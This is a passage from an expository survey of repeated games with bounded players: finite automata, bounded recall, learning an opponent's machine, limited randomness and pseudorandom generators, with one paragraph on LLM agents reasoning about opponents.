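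### Partial prediction below the threshold

A machine with far fewer than 2ⁿ states may still predict some of her moves. Suppose it has 2^(θn) states, with θ between 0 and 1. At the start of each pass through her loop, its state can carry at most θn bits of information about her n-bit sequence. The question is how many flips this information can help it predict.

Let H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It equals 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way. The probability that a given prediction method is right on at least a share p of n fair flips is about 2^(−(1−H(p))n). The larger machine has 2^(θn) states and can choose among 2^(θn) methods, one for each starting state. One of them is likely to reach the share p only if θ is at least 1−H(p). The most the larger machine can win is therefore the share p for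 which 1−H(p) = θ.

For a weaker player with 100 states the limits are roughly as follows:

| θ | States of the larger machine | Share of rounds it can win | Weaker player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,000 | 68% | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | about 10¹⁵ | 89% | −0.78 |
| 0.9 | about 10²⁷ | 98.7% | −0.97 |
| 1 | about 10³⁰ | 100% | −1 |

The first row is consistent with Ben-Porath's theorem, even though 1,000 is only ten times 100, because the theorem describes what happens as n grows. If both machines grow and the larger one stays ten times the size of the smaller, θ goes to zero and the advantage disappears.

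Neyman's *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata (Extended Abstract)* generalizes this limit to any zero-sum game. The limit is exact when the weaker player's machine ignores her opponent's moves, as the looping machine does. It stays the same if the larger machine can also randomize its moves and transitions. If the weaker player's machine can react to her opponent's moves, she might do better, though nobody has worked out how much, so the figures in the table are then guaranteed minimums.

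Neyman had conjectured in his survey that, as the machines grow, the value approaches a limit that depends only on θ, and that this limit changes smoothly with θ except perhaps for one jump. Neyman and Spencer ruled out a jump at the threshold for full prediction. They listed the rest of the conjecture as open in 2008, and it appears to remain open.

### How many rounds prediction takes

With a long-run average, the stronger player can lose the first 10²⁴ rounds without lowering his payoff. In a game of fixed length, he has to learn quickly. Neyman and Okada (1998), in *Two-Person Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied a player with a limited automaton against an unlimited opponent. Neyman and Spencer credit them with showing that the unlimited player can hold the limited player close to the pure maxmin when the number of rounds is much larger than n log n.

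A majority-vote strategy shows where n log n comes from. The unlimited player keeps a list of all the n-state machines that fit the play so far, and in each round he predicts the move that most of them would make. Every wrong prediction removes at least half the list. The list starts with n^(2n+1)·2ⁿ machines, so he can be wrong at most (2n+1)·log₂n + n times. For n = 10, he loses at most 79 rounds, while the player who tried candidates one at a time might have lost 10²⁴. For n = 1,000, he loses at most about 21,000 rounds, or 2% of a game of a million rounds.

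The same number is the most uncertainty he can have about her at the start. Neyman and Okada (1999), in *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games*, define the entropy of a randomly chosen strategy and use it to study both automata and players with short memories. If a player draws her machine at random from a finite set, her strategy has limited entropy, and each round that her opponent cannot predict uses up some of it.

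In the other direction, a weaker player with n states is safe for n rounds, because her machine can play n independent coin flips before it has to repeat itself. Neyman conjectured that the unlimited player gains nothing as long as the number of rounds is far below n log n. For n = 1,000, where n·log₂n is about 10,000, the open question is roughly whether she stays safe between 1,000 and 10,000 rounds. Her machine's transitions contain enough information for that many unpredictable moves, but no one has shown how to use it to produce moves that an unlimited opponent cannot predict. This conjecture was also open in 2008, and nobody appears to have proved it since.

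A finite machine that has to find the smaller automaton's loop by guessing is much slower than an unlimited player. Neyman's random-guess machine may need up to n² rounds for each block, or about 5 million rounds in total with n = 10 and 512,000 states.

### Short memories and costly states

Ehud Lehrer proved a similar result in 1988 for players with bounded recall, who base each move only on a fixed number of recent rounds. If the weaker player remembers the last n rounds and the stronger player the last m, and log m divided by n goes to zero as n grows, the weaker player can guarantee nearly the value.

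Neyman's proof reuses the random loop, but the weaker player makes it much longer than her memory. A player who remembers 100 rounds might draw a loop of a million flips. The chance that any stretch of 100 flips appears twice in it is less than 1 in 10¹⁸, so she can work out her place in the loop from her own last 100 moves. An opponent who remembers 1,000 rounds could have seen any of 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰⁰, possible histories. For a loop of this length, that corresponds to a θ of 0.002, and he can win at most about 53% of the rounds.

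A player who remembers n rounds can also hold out against an unlimited opponent for longer than a player with n states. Neyman shows that the opponent gains nothing against a player with n rounds of memory until the number of rounds is exponential in n. He conjectures that the opponent gains the full advantage once the number of rounds exceeds an exponential in n with a large enough constant.

Bounded recall limits a player in a different way from a small number of states, as an example from Ben-Porath illustrates. In it, a player of the prisoner's dilemma punishes a defection in the first round for ever, but forgives any later defection as soon as the opponent cooperates again. A machine with three states can do this because it can remember the first round while forgetting later ones. No player with bounded recall can do it, however long its memory, because the first round eventually drops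 out of that memory.

The zero-sum results also determine the lowest payoff each player can be held to in other games, and therefore which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. Ben-Porath shows that in any two-player game, as long as the larger machine's size is less than exponential in the smaller's, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach those of the folk theorem for players with unlimited computational power. Neyman and Spencer find that once the larger machine is big enough to predict the smaller one, the weaker player's minimum drops to her pure maxmin, while the stronger player's rises to what he can secure by replying to a move he has foreseen. Prediction makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because both minimums are 1 with or without it.

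The results so far fix the sizes of the machines in advance. Baskov (2019), in *Equilibrium payoffs in repeated two-player zero-sum games of finite automata*, lets the players choose the sizes but penalizes each player in proportion to the number of states in their machine. As the penalty goes to zero, the value of the game approaches the value of the stage game, and Baskov also estimates how fast.

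Charging for states can remove most of a larger automaton's advantage in matching pennies. Suppose each state costs a millionth of a unit. The best and worst payoffs differ by only 2, so the stronger player would never buy more than 2 million states. The weaker player can buy 10,000 states for 0.01 and use them to repeat a random sequence of 10,000 moves. A machine with 2 million states wins at most about 53% of rounds against this sequence, so the weaker player loses roughly 0.05 a round, plus 0.01 in fees. An exponentially larger machine would do better, but its fees would exceed its winnings. This result depends on charging by the state. If the fee were for bits of memory, twenty more bits would multiply the number of states by a million and cost the stronger player very little.

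## Working out which automaton the opponent is using

A player who wants to profit from an opponent's automaton has to identify the machine and then find the best response to it. The exponentially larger machines in the last section did both during play. Finding a best response takes computation, which a strong player has plenty of, but even a player with unlimited computation has to use up rounds of play to identify the machine.

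### The best response to a known machine

Suppose the weaker player in the prisoner's dilemma uses a machine that forgives one defection, but after two in a row defects until the opponent cooperates again.

| State | Machine's move | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | he gets 3, next state 1 | he gets 4, next state 2 |
| 2 | cooperates | he gets 3, next state 1 | he gets 4, next state 3 |
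| 3 | defects | he gets 0, next state 1 | he gets 1, next state 3 |

An opponent who knows this table can draw it as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each of his moves. His long-run average depends only on the loop he ends up in. Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, point out that he need only consider loops that pass through each state at most once. A loop that visits some state twice splits there into two shorter loops, and its average lies between theirs, so one of the shorter loops is at least as good. This machine has four such loops:

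| Loop | Payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (state 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate (states 1 and 2) | 4, 3 | 3.5 |
| Defect, defect, cooperate (states 1, 2 and 3) | 4, 4, 0 | 2.67 |
| Always defect (state 3) | 1 | 1 |

The best response is to defect in every other round. It earns him 3.5 and leaves the machine with 1.5.

Large machines have too many loops to list, but *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) notes that dynamic programming finds the best one efficiently. The player picks a state and works out the highest total payoff he can have on reaching each state after one round. He uses those totals to find the highest totals after two rounds, and so on up to n rounds, where n is the number of states. Whenever a path returns to the state he picked, he divides its total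 by its length to get the loop's average payoff per round. Doing this from every state and keeping the loop with the highest average takes about 2n³ steps, or 2 billion for a machine with a thousand states, which a laptop can do in seconds.

The method also works against an opponent who bases each move on the last K rounds, because those rounds then serve as the machine's state. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove that some best response to such an opponent is deterministic and needs at most the same K rounds of memory, even if the opponent randomizes. They give later rounds less weight, whereas the loops above use the long-run average.

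### When the best response is hard to compute

The work of finding a best response grows quickly with the number of opponents. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that the problem takes polynomial time against known automata if the number of players is fixed, but is "difficult" otherwise. The graph needs a point for every combination of the opponents' states, so one ten-state opponent requires ten points and ten such opponents require ten billion.

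A single opponent who draws her automaton at random from a known list is also hard to respond to optimally, because the player has to track the state each automaton on the list would be in. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) shows that neither finding a best-response automaton nor checking whether a given automaton is one can then be done in polynomial time. Both problems become polynomial if the number of automata on the list is fixed in advance.

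The player may also have to decide whether to find out which machine he faces. Suppose it is either the forgiving machine above or grim, which never forgives. Both cooperate for as long as he does, so he can tell them apart only by defecting. He gets 3 a round if he never defects, while after a single defection he can earn 3.5 a round against the forgiving machine but at most 1 against grim. Testing is worthwhile only if the chance of facing the forgiving machine is above 80%, so at even odds he does better to keep cooperating without finding out which machine he faces.

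Zhu and Lin find that the best response to an opponent chosen at random from a group with short memories is hard to compute and may need unlimited memory. One likely reason it may need so much is that a clue from an early round can stay useful forever, while a player with a fixed memory eventually forgets it.

Limiting the size of the player's own machine also makes the problem harder. *On players with a bounded number of states* (Papadimitriou, 1992) is the standard source, and Mor and colleagues summarize its result as showing that the tighter the limit, the harder it is to design the optimal automaton. With fewer states than the opponent's machine, the player may be unable to follow the best loop. A one-state machine facing the forgiving machine above can do no better than always cooperate, which earns 3 instead of 3.5. The player also can't just look for short loops, because a small machine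 that reacts to its opponent's moves can trace a long one. He has to search among machines, of which there are far more.

A simpler device can therefore take more computation to design. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, describe a related gap between playing a best response and finding it. Some automaton can always play a best response to a given automaton. A general-purpose computer can always work out what that response is, but there may be no automaton that can.

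### A machine with a password

In all these cases, the player at least knew which machines he might face. If he knows only their size, he has to experiment, and Fortnow and Whang show how expensive this can be in the prisoner's dilemma. They build a machine that defects until its opponent has played a secret sequence of moves. It then cooperates for as long as he defects, and starts again from the beginning if he cooperates. A machine with n states can hold a password of n − 1 moves. With four states and the password "cooperate, defect, defect", it looks like this:

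| State | Machine's move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | defects | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | defects | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | cooperates | 1 | 4 |

An opponent who knows the password can earn 4 a round forever. One who doesn't know it sees only defections until he completes it, so he can't tell whether he is one move away or has made no progress. There are eight possible three-move passwords, and he can try them all in ten rounds because successive attempts can overlap. The sequence cccdcdddcc (c for cooperate, d for defect) contains all eight. If the password is cdd, this sequence gets the machine to start cooperating after seven rounds.

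He can do no better than overlap his attempts, because each round completes at most one new password. So whatever strategy he uses, some password will still be untried after 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. For a machine with 21 states, that is 1,048,576 rounds.

A sequence that covers all the passwords cooperates about half the time, so a player searching for the password averages a payoff of about 0.5 a round instead of the 1 he could get by always defecting. In the worst case at n = 21, he does better than by always defecting only if the game lasts longer than about 1.2 million rounds.

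More computing power does not shorten the search, because the player lacks information that only the machine's replies can supply. Fortnow and Whang point out that a polynomial-time program could play the dominant strategy against connected machines by playing simply for an exponential number of rounds, since its allowed running time grows with the length of the history. The grace period they allow against vengeful machines does not remove the delay either, because the password machine is connected and the player can always find the password eventually.

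### Hidden terms and simple ones

The password machine is only a device for the proof, since its owner gets nothing once an opponent has the password. Mor and colleagues put a password in a machine that its owner might want to use. Half of its states form a loop that gives the two players agreed average payoffs, which can be close to any pair the folk theorem allows. Any departure from the loop leads into the other half, a punishment chain, and a randomly chosen password leads out of it.

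If the automaton has 40 states, a newcomer has to choose correctly between two moves in each of the 20 states of the loop, with no hint on his first visit. He has about one chance in a million of completing the loop without a mistake. If he makes a mistake, he has to find a password of 20 moves, which can take about a million rounds.

They then look for a class of machines that an opponent can learn quickly. For each pair of payoffs, they consider the machines with the fewest states and choose the one that switches least often between kinds of outcome. Such a machine has one loop and one uniform punishment chain. Since the prisoner's dilemma has only four outcomes, there are fewer than 24Q³ such machines with Q states. For Q = 100 this is 24 million, whereas a password of 50 moves has about 10¹⁵ possibilities. According to the paper's theorem, learning takes time proportional to Q, but the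 counting argument supports only the weaker claim that the time is polynomial.

A plain machine also suits the blackmail described earlier better than an obscure one, since the opponent has to discover its terms.

### Why matching pennies is easier

In matching pennies a correct prediction wins in any state, so the player doesn't have to search for a hidden state, and each loss proves that his current hypothesis about the machine is wrong. With the majority-vote strategy from the last section, he would lose at most about 210 rounds to a 21-state machine, whereas he might need a million rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. But he would have to keep a list of about 10⁶³ candidate machines, which only a player with unlimited computing power could do.

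Fortnow and Whang found a strategy that needs only a polynomial number of rounds and a polynomial amount of computation. It adapts a method that Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire developed for inferring automata from their behaviour. Their learner cannot reset the machine, so it uses a homing sequence to work out which state the machine is in. This is a series of moves after which the learner can tell the machine's current state from its responses, whatever state it started in.

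Suppose a machine repeats heads, heads, tails whatever the other player does. After one round of heads, its next move could be either heads or tails. Two rounds reveal its position in the loop, because heads-heads is followed by tails, heads-tails by the first heads of the loop, and tails-heads by the second. Any two moves by the other player are therefore a homing sequence for this machine.

If a player doesn't know the machine, he has no homing sequence for it, so he starts with a trial sequence and improves it. He assumes that the machine has at most n states and keeps a separate list of winning moves for each response he has seen.

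1. He plays the trial sequence, notes the machine's response, and finds the list for that response. If the response is new, he starts an empty list.
2. He plays the moves on the list. If one of them loses, two different states must have given the same response, so the trial sequence was not a homing sequence. He adds the moves on the list to the end of it, discards all the lists and starts again.
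3. If none of them loses, he plays heads. He adds heads to the list if this wins and tails if it loses, then returns to step 1.
4. When a list is longer than n² + 3n moves, the machine must be repeating a loop. He finds the loop and plays it for ever.

Each time the player lengthens the sequence, it separates at least one more pair of states. A ten-state machine has 45 pairs, so he lengthens it at most 45 times. If the results contradict his assumed value of n, he doubles that value and starts over.

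The polynomial bound is still large. Multiplying out the lengths in the proof gives very roughly n⁹/8 rounds, which is smaller than 2ⁿ⁻¹ only for machines with more than about 50 states. This is a crude upper limit, and the strategy may need far fewer rounds in practice, but the proof establishes only how the number of rounds grows.

### Influencing the opponent as well as predicting it

Freund and colleagues use a game called "contract" to distinguish prediction from influence. Both players decide whether to sign, and the learner gets 1 if both do and 0 otherwise. Predicting that the opponent will not sign doesn't help the learner, who then gets 0 whatever he does.

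Freund and colleagues study an opponent who signs only if the learner has recently made a sacrifice, meaning that he declined to sign when she was willing. Suppose she checks the previous two rounds, and he starts with one sacrifice already counted. If he signs whenever she does, he earns a payoff twice and then never again. If he alternates between declining and signing, she signs in every round and he averages 0.5. Freund and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that earns at least half the best possible payoff against any opponent of this type, without knowing in advance which rounds she checks.

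Even in this game, predicting the opponent's moves is sometimes enough. Another opponent signs as long as the learner's share of successful rounds is below some threshold. The learner's optimal strategy is then to predict her move and copy it, and he can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range in which it might lie. He makes at most 2·log₂N wrong predictions in N rounds, or about 40 in a million rounds.

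### Opponents that use chance

If the machine's moves involve chance, a lost round no longer proves anything. Freund and colleagues consider machines in which each state has a coin, possibly biased, that sets the move, while the learner's move still determines the next state. The password trick then works in matching pennies too. If every state but the last flips a fair coin, the learner averages 0 until he finds the sequence that leads to the last state, where the coin is biased and he can profit.

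They show that a learner can do nearly as well as possible, in any game and in polynomial time, if random moves visit every state of the machine within a polynomial number of rounds with probability above one half. To find out which state the machine is in, the learner repeats the same sequence of moves many times. The machine's states eventually recur at a fixed interval of repetitions, and by trying each possible interval he can estimate the biases of the coins at the states it passes through.

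When the next state is also random, he may never know where he is, even with a full description of the machine. Freund and colleagues prove that even approximating his best payoff over a polynomial number of rounds is then PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Almost all computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient solution.

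There may be no best strategy against an automaton. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for matching pennies that starts by showing heads. Each time the player plays tails, and so loses the round, the machine has a one-half chance of moving to a state where it shows heads for ever. The player can't see whether it has moved, and if he plays heads too early, he averages 0 in the long run. Playing tails for k rounds before switching to heads gives him a long-run average of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so waiting one round longer is always better, but playing tails for ever gives him −1. This is a mild limit, since waiting ten rounds already brings his average within a thousandth of 1.

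### An opponent that checks for programs

Fortnow and Whang's strongest negative result is that an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma can use a polynomial-time program that limits every computable strategy to a long-run average payoff of 2.5, although 4 is possible.

Her strategy divides the game into phases, each as long as all the previous ones together, and cooperates or defects for a whole phase at a time. In each phase, she tests the guess that her opponent is running program number i and that this program took exactly k steps to choose his move in a particular earlier round. She runs program i for k steps on the history up to that round. If it stops after exactly k steps and gives the move he made, she defects for the whole phase.

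A player who follows any program will be caught infinitely often. At the end of each phase in which this happens, his average is at most 2.5, halfway between 4 and 1. Higher averages between these phases do not help him, because Fortnow and Whang score a player by the lowest level to which his average keeps returning. To escape, he would have to choose a different move from the suspected program's in every tested round. This would require knowing whether the program ever stops, which no computer can determine for every program (the "halting problem").

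The result has little practical use, because with any ordinary numbering of the guesses she catches a program that takes 1,000 steps only after about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds. The result also depends on her ability to reward and punish. In matching pennies, trying the candidates one at a time works against polynomial-time programs as it does against automata.

### Opponents with a short memory of unknown length

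These results describe the worst case, and a player with a good idea of how opponents tend to behave may learn much faster. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies this idea to large language models. The agent infers a likely strategy for its opponent from the moves so far and plans a response. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to an equilibrium if their initial beliefs do not rule out the opponent's true strategy. In tests, copies of the open model Qwen 3.5-27B played each other in five repeated games. As the theory predicts, agents that inferred whole strategies could sustain outcomes such as cooperation, while agents that predicted only the next move generally could not. The theorem does not cover games like rock-paper-scissors, and the players in the tests were equally strong.

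Masoumian and Wright (2024), in *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, make no assumption about which strategies are likely. Their learner knows only an upper limit on how many recent rounds the opponent's moves depend on. The opponent may randomize but must not be vengeful. The learner runs a separate learning procedure for each possible memory length. It drops a length when the rewards fall short of what the procedure would guarantee if that length were right, and it divides the rounds so that no remaining procedure falls too far behind the others.

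Over T rounds, the learner's total shortfall compared with the best response grows in proportion to √T, so the shortfall per round shrinks to zero. The total shortfall depends mainly on the opponent's true memory length and only weakly on the upper limit. It grows exponentially with the true length, and Masoumian and Wright prove that no learner can avoid this. If the learner has A possible moves, the opponent has B, and the opponent remembers m rounds, the total shortfall in the worst case is at least on the order of √(Aᵐ⁻¹Bᵐ⁻¹T)/m. By this bound, if the learner has two moves and the opponent has three, lengthening the opponent's memory from ten rounds to eleven means that the learner needs about five times as many rounds to reach the same shortfall per round.

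## Random and pseudorandom play as protection for the weaker player

Every method of identifying an opponent's machine relies on past moves to reveal something about later ones. A player who flips a fair, private coin in each round of matching pennies reveals nothing, so she is safe against any opponent. But she may have fewer flips than rounds, or a biased coin.

### Too few coins

*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that if the weaker player has fewer than (1 − γ)n random bits (fair flips) for n rounds, an unlimited opponent has a deterministic strategy that wins at least γ a round on average. With 900 flips for 1,000 rounds, she loses at least 100 units. She would lose the same 100 if she flipped for the first 900 rounds and played heads in the rest, so no other way of spreading out the flips does better.

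The opponent uses the majority vote from the automaton games, taken over all the coin outcomes still possible for her. If a share p of these outcomes lead to the majority move, then on average he wins 2p − 1 in that round and his uncertainty about her coins falls by the entropy H(p).

| Share p that agrees | Average winnings | Bits learned | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
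| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is never below 1, so over 1,000 rounds it comes to at least 1,000. Her 900 flips contain only 900 bits for him to learn, so at least 100 of the total must be winnings.

The middle row shows why half-random moves are wasteful. Suppose her coin lands heads 60% of the time. Its entropy is 0.97 bits per flip, so 1,000 flips contain 971 bits, almost as many as 1,000 fair flips. If she had 971 fair flips and played the other 29 rounds predictably, she would lose 29 units on average. With the biased coin, she loses an average of 200 to an opponent who always bets on heads.

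John von Neumann suggested a way to get fair results from a biased coin. The weaker player flips it twice, plays heads if the result is heads-tails and tails if it is tails-heads, and flips twice more if the two flips agree. The two orders are equally likely whatever the bias. With a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, this takes about 4.2 flips per move on average, so it helps only if flips are plentiful.

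Matching pennies also has no exact equilibrium when the players have too few random bits. Budinich and Fortnow prove that an n-round game has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than an average of γ a round by switching strategy, if and only if both players have (1 − γ)n random bits. In this equilibrium, both players flip coins until they run out, after which one always plays heads and the other alternates heads and tails. Payoffs in the remaining γn rounds average 0, but either player could win all of those rounds by switching, which would gain γ a round averaged over the whole game.

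Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend the result to all two-player zero-sum games. If playing one round safely takes β bits, playing n rounds safely takes βn bits. A player whose strategy has a fixed percentage less randomness loses a fixed amount per round, however long the game. They also restate a theorem by Neyman and Okada (2000) that gives the payoff a player can guarantee with a given entropy per round, if she may distribute it unevenly across rounds. With half a bit per round in matching pennies, a player who always uses a coin that lands heads 89% of the time can lose an average of 0.78 of her stake per round. If she instead flips a fair coin every second round, she loses at most 0.50 on average, which is the best possible.

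If the weaker player makes her random draws before play begins, she also has to keep track of which one comes next. *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (Neyman and Okada, 2009) studies a player whose memory grows during the game and whose opponent remembers everything. If she remembers fewer than some constant times log t rounds at round t, she can guarantee only her pure maxmin, but with a larger constant she can guarantee the value. The share of the past that she needs to remember to guarantee the value therefore shrinks towards zero.

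She needs so little memory because she can find her place from her own recent moves, like the player with the long random loop. Her last 50 moves are enough for a million rounds, since the chance that any 50-move stretch repeats is less than 1 in 2,000. For a billion rounds, 70 moves keep the chance below the same limit.

### Games that need only one coin

Outside zero-sum games, threats can replace most of the randomness. Hubáček and colleagues add two moves to matching pennies, "cooperate" and "punish". If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If one cooperates and the other plays heads or tails, the cooperator gets −3 and the other gets 6. If both play heads or tails, they get the payoffs of ordinary matching pennies. If only one player punishes, both get −3, and if both punish, each gets −4. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to flip a fair coin, which gives each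 an average of 0.

In a game of n rounds, both players can cooperate until the last round and then flip one coin each. If either shows a coin early, the other punishes for the rest of the game. The cheater gains 3 once but then loses at least 3, because they get −3 in the last round instead of 0. One coin flip each is therefore enough for a game of any length.

This works because the one-round equilibrium gives each player a higher payoff than the opponent could hold them to, which leaves room for punishment. In a zero-sum game the two amounts are equal, so this kind of punishment is impossible. The threat in this example is not fully credible, since the punisher also loses 3 a round. Hubáček and colleagues note that credible threats are possible if the one-round game has two equilibria that give each player different payoffs.

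A predictable player is not always exploitable in such games. In another variant, the column player has a move that gives the row player exactly 0, whatever she does. He could play it in every round, and she would gain nothing from knowing this.

### Stretching a short seed

Against an opponent with limited computing time, the weaker player can expand a few random bits into a much longer sequence that looks random to the opponent. This requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

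More exactly, a function is one-way if a polynomial-time program computes it, but every family of polynomial-size circuits (networks of logic gates, one for each input length n, whose size grows no faster than a power of n) almost always fails to invert it. Given the output for a random input of length n, the circuits' chance of finding an input that produces it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c.

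A pseudorandom generator is a procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no opponent with limited computing time can distinguish from a truly random one. The procedure is deterministic, and the opponent may know exactly how it works as long as the seed stays secret. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved in 1999 that such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. If they exist, the seed can be as short as any fixed positive power of the sequence's length, such as its square root, once the sequence is long enough. With a square-root seed, 1,000 bits would cover a million rounds.

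Budinich and Fortnow prove by reduction that a player who uses such a generator is safe. They assume that someone can beat her and turn his strategy into a tool for breaking the generator:

1. Suppose a polynomial-time opponent wins 51% of the rounds against the generator's output. Then in at least one round, say round 700, his chance of winning is at least 51%.
2. Someone who wants to know whether a sequence came from the generator or from a fair coin can play it against this opponent's strategy and note who wins round 700.
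3. If the sequence came from a fair coin, the opponent wins that round exactly half the time, because the flip in round 700 is independent of everything he has seen.
4. If it came from the generator, he wins at least 51% of the time. The two kinds of sequence therefore give different results, and since the test runs in polynomial time, the generator was not pseudorandom after all.

The test does not depend on how the opponent makes his predictions. The same argument rules out any advantage that shrinks no faster than a fixed power of n, so he can do only negligibly better than 0. If she spends n² steps on the game, he can spend n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰ and still gain almost nothing, provided n is large enough.

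Conversely, if one-way functions do not exist, neither do pseudorandom generators. A theorem Andrew Yao proved in 1982 then implies that an efficient program can predict some of the moves of any player who relies on a short seed. Approximate equilibria with few random bits therefore exist for polynomial-time players if and only if one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

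Hubáček and colleagues show that in a world without one-way functions, short seeds would fail in every two-player zero-sum game in which randomizing matters. In their proof, the opponent plays safely while an algorithm by Naor and Guy Rothblum learns the seed from the player's moves. He then plays a best response to the predicted move in one round. This guarantees him only a small advantage, which shrinks as the game gets longer. When they wrote, it was not known whether he could efficiently win a fixed amount per round, even in matching pennies.

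The reduction also makes games easier to analyse, because one can treat pseudorandom moves as truly random and deal with the cryptography separately. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) develops this approach for games that use cryptography more generally, without adjusting the players' payoffs to suit a particular implementation.

### What an unlimited opponent does to the generator

Against an unlimited opponent, a pseudorandom generator gives the weaker player no more protection than the random bits in its seed. If the seed has 1,000 bits, the opponent can predict each move by majority vote among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible seeds, dropping those that past play has ruled out. The opponent is then wrong at most 1,000 times in a million rounds and wins an average of at least 0.998 a round. Budinich and Fortnow point out that this vote is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody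 knows how to do efficiently.

The weaker player can thus lose almost nothing or almost everything to a much stronger opponent, depending on whether he can break her generator. Each bit she adds to the seed takes one more coin flip and doubles the number of seeds he would have to try. This favours her as long as trying seeds is his best method. But he may find a weakness in the generator that makes most of that work unnecessary, a risk she would not face if she used true coin flips throughout.

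### Trading computing time for coins

An even shorter seed is enough if the opponent's running time has a known limit. Budinich and Fortnow consider a player with only M·log₂n random bits for n rounds, where M is a constant. For 1,000 rounds and M = 10, that is about 100 bits. An opponent who could try all n^M seeds would beat this player, so the opponent's running time must be at most n^k, with M sufficiently larger than k. The result also assumes that some problems solvable in exponential time have no circuits much smaller than exponential size, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

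The player with the tiny seed must also run longer than the opponent, because the generator itself takes more than n^k steps. Only the stronger player can therefore use extra running time in place of random bits in this way. The weaker player in this equilibrium uses an ordinary cryptographic generator with a longer seed, which protects her against any polynomial-time opponent.

Impatience also reduces the number of coin flips needed. If each round counts for 1% less than the one before, a player who flips a coin for the first 917 rounds and is completely predictable afterwards risks less than 0.01 units in total, even if the game never ends.

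### The factoring game

Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, analyse a game in which Alice names a whole number and Bob wins if he can find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser 1. In traditional game theory Bob always wins, because a player with unlimited computing power can find the factors. Fortnow and Santhanam reduce each player's payoff by a small fraction for every step of computation, with a smaller fraction for the player with the faster computer. If a payoff halves after one second, for example, a machine that does a million steps a second loses about a millionth per step, and one that does a trillion loses about a trillionth. They consider what happens as both fractions shrink, with Bob's always a fixed power of Alice's. If factoring is easy on average, Bob wins in every equilibrium. If it is hard, there is an equilibrium in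 which Alice names a long random number and Bob gives up at once, because his payoff would be worth almost nothing by the time he found the factors.

Even when factoring is hard, the game has another equilibrium in which Alice names the number 2 and Bob wins, though Fortnow and Santhanam argue that she can avoid it because she moves first. Bob could also quickly look up the answer in a table of all the numbers she might name and their factors. But the table would have to grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, so he would save computing time only by using an impossible amount of hardware.

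Hubáček and colleagues describe work by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass in which computation lowers a player's payoff. Rock-paper-scissors then has no equilibrium if randomizing lowers the payoff more than playing a fixed move does. A player who is otherwise indifferent between the three moves would do better by always playing one of them, and the other player would then take advantage of it.

### People as a source of random moves

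People who try to invent a random sequence tend to switch between heads and tails too often and avoid long runs. Suppose a player of matching pennies switches 60% of the time. An opponent who remembers only her last move can bet on a switch every time and win 0.2 a round on average, as with the biased coin above. She has 97% of the randomness she needs, but the shortfall is spread over every round, so her opponent can exploit it in every round.

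Two engineers at Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, built machines in the 1950s that used such habits to win at matching pennies against people. Shannon's, the simpler machine, distinguished eight situations, according to whether the person had won or lost the round before last, whether she had then repeated her move or switched, and whether she had won or lost after that. For each situation, the machine recorded whether she had repeated or switched the last two times it came up. If she had done the same thing both times, it bet that she would do so again. Otherwise it played at random.

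How well this works depends on how strong her habits are. Suppose she follows her usual habit with probability q in every situation. The machine then wins with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q), which is 58% if q is 0.7 and 52% if q is 0.6. An opponent who already knew her habits would win 70% and 60% of the time in these cases. The machine wins less often because it has to learn her habits during play, using two bits of memory for each situation.

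A player who realizes what the machine is doing can trick it by building up a habit and then breaking it, but this depends on her being the better predictor. Flipping a coin protects her even if the machine predicts better, and it works equally well against a relay machine and a supercomputer.

Games can also get better randomness from people. Hubáček and colleagues mention a proposal by Ran Halprin and Moni Naor to have people play a zero-sum game and use their moves as input for generating pseudorandom sequences. The opponent gives them a reason to be unpredictable, and since the game is zero-sum, playing well requires new randomness in every round.

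### Two weaker players against a stronger third

With three players, randomness can also be used to attack. Suppose three people each put down a coin, and the third loses 1 if all three coins match and nothing otherwise. If the first two flip fair coins independently, the third loses a quarter of the time, whatever they do. If the first two could always show the same side, chosen by a single secret flip, the third would lose half the time. To do this, the first two need a shared secret that the third cannot work out.

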